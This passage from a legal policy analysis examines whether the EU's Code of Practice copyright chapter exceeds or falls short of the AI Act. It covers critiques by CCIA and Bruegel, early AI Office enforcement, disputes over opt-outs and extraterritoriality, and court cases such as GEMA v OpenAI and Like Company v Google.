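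CCIA did not explain its claim, but there is a case for it. A signatory has made specific promises that the AI Office can check one by one, such as publishing information about its crawlers. A company outside the Code has to meet only the Act's general duty, and it might do so with a simpler policy with no complaints mechanism. The promises may also become more demanding after a company signs. In its reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission announced a study of technologies against infringing AI-generated content and said the results would feed into the measure on model outputs. It also said the Code is meant to evolve.

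The argument depends on the AI Office accepting less from non-signatories than the chapter requires of signatories. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, suggests that it may not. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), he wrote that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is his description of the office's expectations, not a legal rule, and the Act requires providers to comply only with the duties it sets out. But if the office does use the chapters as its benchmark, a company that refuses one saves little work and must also prove that its own measures are equivalent.

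Signatories also have a say in how the AI Office applies the Code. They set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to make the Code's application consistent. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office went through the part of Measure 1.3 on informing rightsholders about crawlers, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, which did not report any new interpretation. Still, learning early what the regulator expects is an advantage when commitments are this loosely worded, and Meta gave up that advantage by not signing.

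On balance, CCIA's claim looks weak. Most of the largest developers signed, including two prominent CCIA members, although they could have refused as Meta did. This suggests that they did not expect signing to leave them worse off. They may have had political or reputational reasons, however, so their signatures don't prove that the chapter is easy to follow.

### Bruegel's explanation

Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, argued in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) that a "subtle weakening of copyright enforcement" had enabled most major developers to sign. It added that "vague formulations" had reassured them by leaving the AI Office a wide margin of interpretation.

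The first half of this explanation is flawed because the weakening Bruegel describes gives companies no reason to sign the Code. The weakened rule requires providers to list only the most relevant internet domains from which they took training data, but it is in the template for the training summary, which also binds non-signatories.

The point about vagueness does apply to the copyright chapter, where signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards and answers within a "reasonable time". CCIA thought the vagueness created legal uncertainty, while Bruegel thought it reassured companies. Which of them is right depends on how the AI Office interprets these terms, so a company has more reason to hesitate before signing if it expects the office to be strict.

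Bruegel accepted the chapter's rules on lawful access and on infringing outputs, but considered opt-outs a growing problem, because more training data improves advanced models and rightsholders are withdrawing more and more of it. It thought licensing would not solve this, because negotiating with millions of online rightsholders would cost too much, and for many small web publishers the cost of a deal could exceed the fee.

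Bruegel also objected to the provision on search engines, writing that the Code "instructs" developers to keep opted-out pages findable. Like CCIA, it mistook an encouragement for an instruction. It argued that people could then use a search engine to find information that AI models are not allowed to use, so AI answers would be worse and people would spend more time searching and reading. But that difference comes from the opt-out, which EU copyright law gives rightsholders. If signatories ignored the encouragement, AI models would not gain access to the pages, and people might have more trouble finding them.

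Bruegel's underlying disagreement is with the law. Bruegel would let AI models learn from all legally accessible content and apply copyright to their output, much as anyone may study a published patent but only its holder may exploit the invention commercially. Peukert and Castets-Renard could not have adopted this approach in a code of practice, because the AI Act expressly requires providers to respect opt-outs.

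### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler described its supervision until then as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the requests concerned the security of the most advanced models. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

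Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the copyright requests, but said the Commission had chosen those that had either not published their training summary or not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright compliance. Refusing to sign the Code was not a criterion. Some recipients must have been non-signatories, since even the longer list of April 2026 had only 28 full signatories. Others may have signed, but signing would not have protected a company that left the Commission's questions unanswered.

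A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. The same round covered missing training summaries, so the figure of 30 is a poor indication of how many copyright policies the AI Office doubts.

There appears to have been no fine or public finding under the copyright policy duty by early December 2026. The AI Office has therefore not yet said publicly whether xAI's or Meta's own copyright measures are an adequate alternative to the chapter. Attention had moved to security by October, when Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

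## Does the chapter go beyond the AI Act or fall short of it?

The rightsholders' coalition thinks the chapter implements too little of the AI Act, while CCIA, Meta and xAI think it adds to the Act. Both sides could be right about different measures, because the Act states the copyright policy duty in a single sentence and lawyers disagree about what it requires. They dispute how much a "policy" must achieve, whether it must cover model outputs, which opt-outs count, and whether the duty applies to training outside the EU.

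### A policy or full compliance

The Amsterdam law professor Hugenholtz (2026) writes in *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht* that Article 53(1)(c), strictly speaking, requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law but does not require compliance itself. He thinks they must probably also carry out the policy in good faith, but they need not follow copyright law perfectly, because no company policy could cover every vague and sometimes contradictory detail. EU copyright law also consists mostly of directives, which take effect through differing national laws. Hugenholtz therefore interprets the provision as a duty to take concrete precautions that the AI Office can supervise.

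The chapter fits this reading well, since nearly all its measures are precautions. The rightsholders' coalition argued instead from the Act's purpose, which it described as helping rightsholders enforce their rights. That aim appears in Recital 107, which explains the training summary. Recitals 105 and 106, which explain the policy duty, mention respect for opt-outs and fair competition between providers, but not help with enforcement. The coalition's argument is therefore stronger against the AI Office's template than against the chapter. The Act requires providers to publish the summary but not the policy, so the drafters did not fall short of the Act by merely encouraging publication.

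Rightsholders have a better argument in the wording of Article 53(1)(c), which requires a policy to "identify and comply with" opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". That is more demanding than a general duty to take precautions. A policy that relies mainly on robots.txt, a format from the 1990s, to identify opt-outs may not satisfy it.

Lawyers also disagree about who can enforce the duty. Hugenholtz classifies it as administrative law, so a breach can lead to a fine but is not in itself a copyright infringement. Some German authors think rightsholders could still sue over a breach in the civil courts. Peukert thinks they cannot, because the Act, unlike the EU's data protection regulation, does not provide for private claims. Hugenholtz expects that the Court of Justice will have to decide the question.

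If Peukert is right, rightsholders depend on the AI Office and on Measure 1.5, the complaints mechanism. Hugenholtz observed that the drafters did not specify what a signatory must do when a complaint is justified. The measure has no takedown procedure like the voluntary one that Dutch internet intermediaries follow. The Act doesn't mention a complaints mechanism for rightsholders, so CCIA can say that the measure adds to the duty, though rightsholders can say that it adds very little.

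### The measure on outputs

The most detailed legal argument that the code goes beyond the AI Act predates the final text. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, April 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the third draft contained duties not found in the Act. Two of his examples concerned copyright: the checks on third-party datasets and the measure against models that repeatedly lead to infringing outputs. He added that the 2019 copyright directive did not contain these duties either, because it does not cover a provider's liability for infringements by others.

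Ebers left open whether the measures were reasonable but objected that the Commission had no power to approve them. He expected the Commission to approve the Code by an implementing act, a decision that carries out an existing law. The Court of Justice has held that such acts "may neither amend nor supplement" the law, even on minor points.

The drafters changed the output measure considerably. In the early drafts, they said a model should not produce output identical or recognisably similar to protected works, which could have covered lawful output such as a parody. In the third draft, they turned to memorisation, meaning that a model retains training content closely enough to reproduce it. In the final text, they dropped the term and asked for safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". Copyright law now determines which outputs the measure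 covers, which ties it more closely to the wording of Article 53(1)(c).

The drafters dropped the dataset checks, which makes half of Ebers's copyright argument moot, but the other half still applies because they kept the output measure and made it stricter. Hugenholtz called the output measure the most remarkable of the five and thinks it goes beyond the rules on text and data mining. Where it concerns a provider's secondary liability (liability for someone else's infringement), he thinks it even goes beyond EU copyright law, because the EU has mostly left that subject to national law.

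The Act supports Measure 1.4 fairly well as applied to a provider's own products. It requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law in general, and opt-outs only "in particular". That law includes the exclusive right of reproduction, which the EU harmonised in 2001. If a company's chatbot prints a protected song lyric, the company may be making an unlawful copy, so a policy against such copies is a policy to comply with EU law. Measure 1.4 also applies when the provider supplies its model to another company whose product prints the lyric, and the charge of overreach is most convincing in that situation.

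### How the Commission approved the Code

Ebers's argument about the Commission's powers has lost most of its force, because the Commission assessed the code's adequacy but did not adopt an implementing act. Article 56(6) of the AI Act describes both procedures. The Commission may "approve" a code and give it general validity in the EU by adopting an implementing act.

It is debatable whether that was enough. The Act lets providers rely on an "approved" code, and it uses that verb only for the second procedure. Peukert concedes that the wording suggests the second procedure is required, and that the Commission seemed to take the same view in its own questions and answers. He still defends the first route by comparison with the data protection regulation, which separates the approval of a code of conduct from a later decision to make it generally valid. He thinks general validity would have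 a drastic effect, since providers could then prove compliance only by following the Code. It makes sense to reserve the more formal procedure for that step.

The Code currently does not bind companies that have not signed it, and companies may promise more than the law requires. But neither an adequacy assessment nor an implementing act can expand the AI Act. If the Commission gave the Code general validity, or fined a non-signatory merely for failing to meet a requirement found only in the Code, Ebers's objection would again apply in full.

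The Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 does little to settle the dispute. According to CADE, it confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Article 53, which include the duty to have a copyright policy. This addresses the objection of rightsholders who consider the chapter inadequate, but it barely addresses CCIA's, because a code can cover every duty in the Act and still add others.

### A ban in a website's terms

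The dispute about opt-outs arises, for example, when a magazine's website terms forbid training AI on its articles but its robots.txt file allows every crawler. A signatory's crawler reads the file, ignores the terms and copies the articles onto a server in the EU.

The signatory has kept its commitments under the Code because it obeyed robots.txt, and a sentence in the terms of use is not one of the other protocols that Measure 1.3 covers. Whether it has infringed copyright depends on what the directive means by reserving rights in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means".

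If plain language is enough, the magazine has opted out and the signatory needed its permission. A recital of the directive supports the magazine's position, since it lists a website's terms and conditions among the possible machine-readable means of opting out.

Peukert (2026) takes the opposite view in *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law*, the slides of a lecture in Kraków. He counts only technical protocols that crawlers can read as machine-readable. On this reading, the magazine's ban would have no effect, and the signatory could rely on the exception if it met the other conditions.

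Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, takes a third view. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he accepts both robots.txt and Google's own signal for refusing AI training as opt-outs. He would also accept terms of use, provided current crawlers reliably interpret them.

| View of the law | Is the copying lawful? | Does the chapter cover the opt-out? |
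|---|---|---|
| Plain language is enough | No, without permission | No |
| Terms count if current crawlers reliably understand them | Depends on the technology | No, if crawlers can understand the terms |
| Only protocols readable by crawlers count | Yes, if the other conditions are met | There is no valid opt-out to cover |

Szpunar's test could become harder on AI companies as their products improve. A company that sells models that can summarise contracts will struggle to argue that software cannot understand a one-sentence ban on training. It could still argue that reading the terms of millions of websites is too slow or error-prone for a crawler, and the word "reliably" allows that argument.

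If Peukert is right, copyright law and the chapter match, but the support he draws from the Code is weak. He cites Measure 1.3, which he drafted himself, as the AI law perspective on the question. Yet he and Castets-Renard left interpretation to the courts, and they accepted in the same measure that rightsholders may opt out in any appropriate manner. Choosing which signals companies should promise to obey can't show that all other signals are invalid.

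### Training outside the EU

If the magazine's articles are copied onto a server in California instead, US law normally governs the copying, because copyright is territorial. But the AI Act applies to every model on the EU market. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, described the reach of the Act's copyright provisions as one of the most prominent uncertainties between the two bodies of law.

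Recital 106 says the duty to have a copyright policy applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training takes place. Quintais argues that these words have no legal effect of their own, because nothing in Article 53 corresponds to them and the Court of Justice does not let a recital create a rule that is missing from the articles. On this reading, providers would need a policy to follow EU copyright law only where that law applies. Hugenholtz explains that the duty would still be useful, because the Commission could act against providers who ignore the copyright rules inside the EU.

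Stieper and Denga reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 study for the EU. They read the recital together with Article 2 of the Act, which covers all providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Giuseppe Abbamonte, a senior Commission official, similarly treats EU copyright standards as a condition for entering the market. On this reading, an American company must follow a policy based on EU law even when it trains its models in the United States. Hugenholtz thinks this view is gaining support, especially among German authors.

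Both readings have awkward consequences. Under Quintais's reading, a provider could avoid much of the duty by training abroad, the advantage that the legislators wanted to prevent. Under Stieper and Denga's, a developer in India would have to follow European rules that do not apply to its copying there, and rightsholders outside Europe may never have heard of the EU's opt-out, let alone used it.

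Hugenholtz suggests a compromise in which only the duty to respect opt-outs applies worldwide. He relies on the words "in particular" in Article 53(1)(c), which single out opt-outs, and on the Code's focus on them. This is sensible in practice, because a crawler can obey robots.txt anywhere without its operator having to study 27 national copyright laws. But "in particular" normally introduces an example of a wider duty, and it is odd for the example to apply in more places than the duty itself.

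The dispute matters less for signatories, because the chapter's crawling commitments have no territorial limit. A signatory that trains in California has promised to obey robots.txt there too. If Quintais is right, the chapter goes beyond the Act on this point, though only for signatories. Meta and xAI have made no such promise, so the outcome of the dispute could determine how much of their American training the AI Office may question.

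### Peukert's consistent reading

Peukert's view on opt-outs is part of a larger argument that courts should interpret copyright law and the AI Act consistently. He acknowledges the objection that they are different laws. He replies that they overlap in scope, that the Act expressly refers to copyright law, and that both are meant to balance fairly the protection of works and the promotion of innovation. He also relies on the EU treaties, which call for consistent policies, and on a December 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice stressed the unity of the EU legal order.

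Peukert also concludes that AI training can qualify as text and data mining, that a model is not an infringing copy of its training content, and that a provider's liability for infringing outputs "is limited to adequate preventive measures". A provider that trained within the exception could thus sell its model in the EU if it had appropriate safeguards.

His conclusion about training has the firmest basis, because it rests on the Act itself. The Act requires model providers to respect opt-outs from the mining exception, which would be pointless if the exception never applied to training. A widely cited German study argued that the exception could not cover AI training, partly because legislators never had such use in mind. But Hugenholtz reports that regional courts in Hamburg and Munich both accepted that AI companies can rely on the exception, and referred to Article 53(1)(c).

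The conclusion about outputs depends more on the Code. Peukert cites Measure 1.4, under which signatories promise safeguards but don't guarantee that a model will never infringe. That is a fair description of what they promise the AI Office, but it doesn't follow that a songwriter has no claim when the safeguards fail, especially given the Code's disclaimer about copyright law. If Measure 1.4 goes beyond the Act, as Hugenholtz partly thinks, it is also poor evidence of what the Act implies.

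### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich I Regional Court had already decided two of these points against the provider. On 11 November 2025 it ruled for GEMA, Germany's music rights society, against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court found that the model itself contained reproductions of the lyrics. It accepted that the mining exception can cover training, but not that the exception allows a model to memorise the works. It also held OpenAI directly liable for the outputs.

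The difference matters most for a company with good safeguards. Suppose its filter blocks almost every attempt to extract a lyric, but one gets through. Under Peukert's approach the company would not be liable if the filter was adequate. Under the Munich approach it is liable for the output, and the copy inside the model infringes copyright even if no user ever sees the lyric. Measure 1.4 could not protect the company from that second claim, since it deals only with what comes out. (Peukert can cite the High Court in London, which rejected the idea of a copy inside the model in *Getty v Stability AI*, though its rulings do not bind EU courts.)

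The Munich ruling also strengthens the drafters' case against the charge of overreach. If providers are directly liable for infringing outputs, safeguards against such outputs are an obvious part of a policy to comply with copyright law.

OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, as the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). That day, the same court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, against the AI music company Suno. It barred Suno from reproducing certain songs or training its model on them without permission. The case concerned six hits, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. That judgment was not final either.

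### Like Company v Google

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its news articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Peukert's colleagues in the European Copyright Society urged the judges to be cautious and called the reference "factually murky". The Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represents Google.

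Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He added for completeness that the mining exception generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026), but cautioned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

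Cornelißen's view of lawful access is stricter than the Code's blacklist of officially recognised piracy sites. He says developers may not collect training data from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries.

Most of the opinion concerns answers for which Gemini retrieves web pages when a user asks a question. Szpunar would let chatbots report the facts in an article. They could infringe the publisher's right if they bypassed a paywall or repeated the article's wording so recognisably that users no longer needed the original. The provider would be liable if such use was inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken adequate measures to prevent it credibly and effectively.

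Peukert can find support in the second condition, which resembles his standard of adequate preventive measures. But either condition is enough, so under the first, a company whose business depends on reusing articles could be liable whatever safeguards it had. The opinion also shows a limit of the chapter, because Measure 1.4 concerns outputs that reproduce training content, and an article a chatbot fetches to answer a question may never have been in the training data.

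The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. If they follow Szpunar's advice and leave the training questions unanswered, the judgment will not settle which opt-outs are valid.

### What Parliament wants

The European Parliament's lead members on the AI Act judged the final Code fairly favourably. They wrote that, despite intense lobbying and time pressure, the AI Office and the drafters had delivered "a compromise that retains core protections". This political judgement covers all three chapters and doesn't resolve the legal dispute about copyright, but it makes it harder to argue that the drafters plainly defied the legislators.

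Parliament nevertheless adopted a resolution in 2026 that asked for considerably more than the chapter contains. According to the text Peukert quotes, a provider that is not completely transparent should face a "rebuttable presumption" that it used any relevant protected work. Such a provider would have to prove, for example, that it had not used a singer's recording, whereas today the singer usually has to prove the use. Parliament also proposed collective licences for each sector, from which individual rightsholders could opt out.

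Peukert and Castets-Renard could not have put either proposal into effect, because a voluntary code cannot change the burden of proof in a copyright lawsuit or create a licence for authors who have not agreed to one. The resolution has no legislative force, so both proposals would need a new law.
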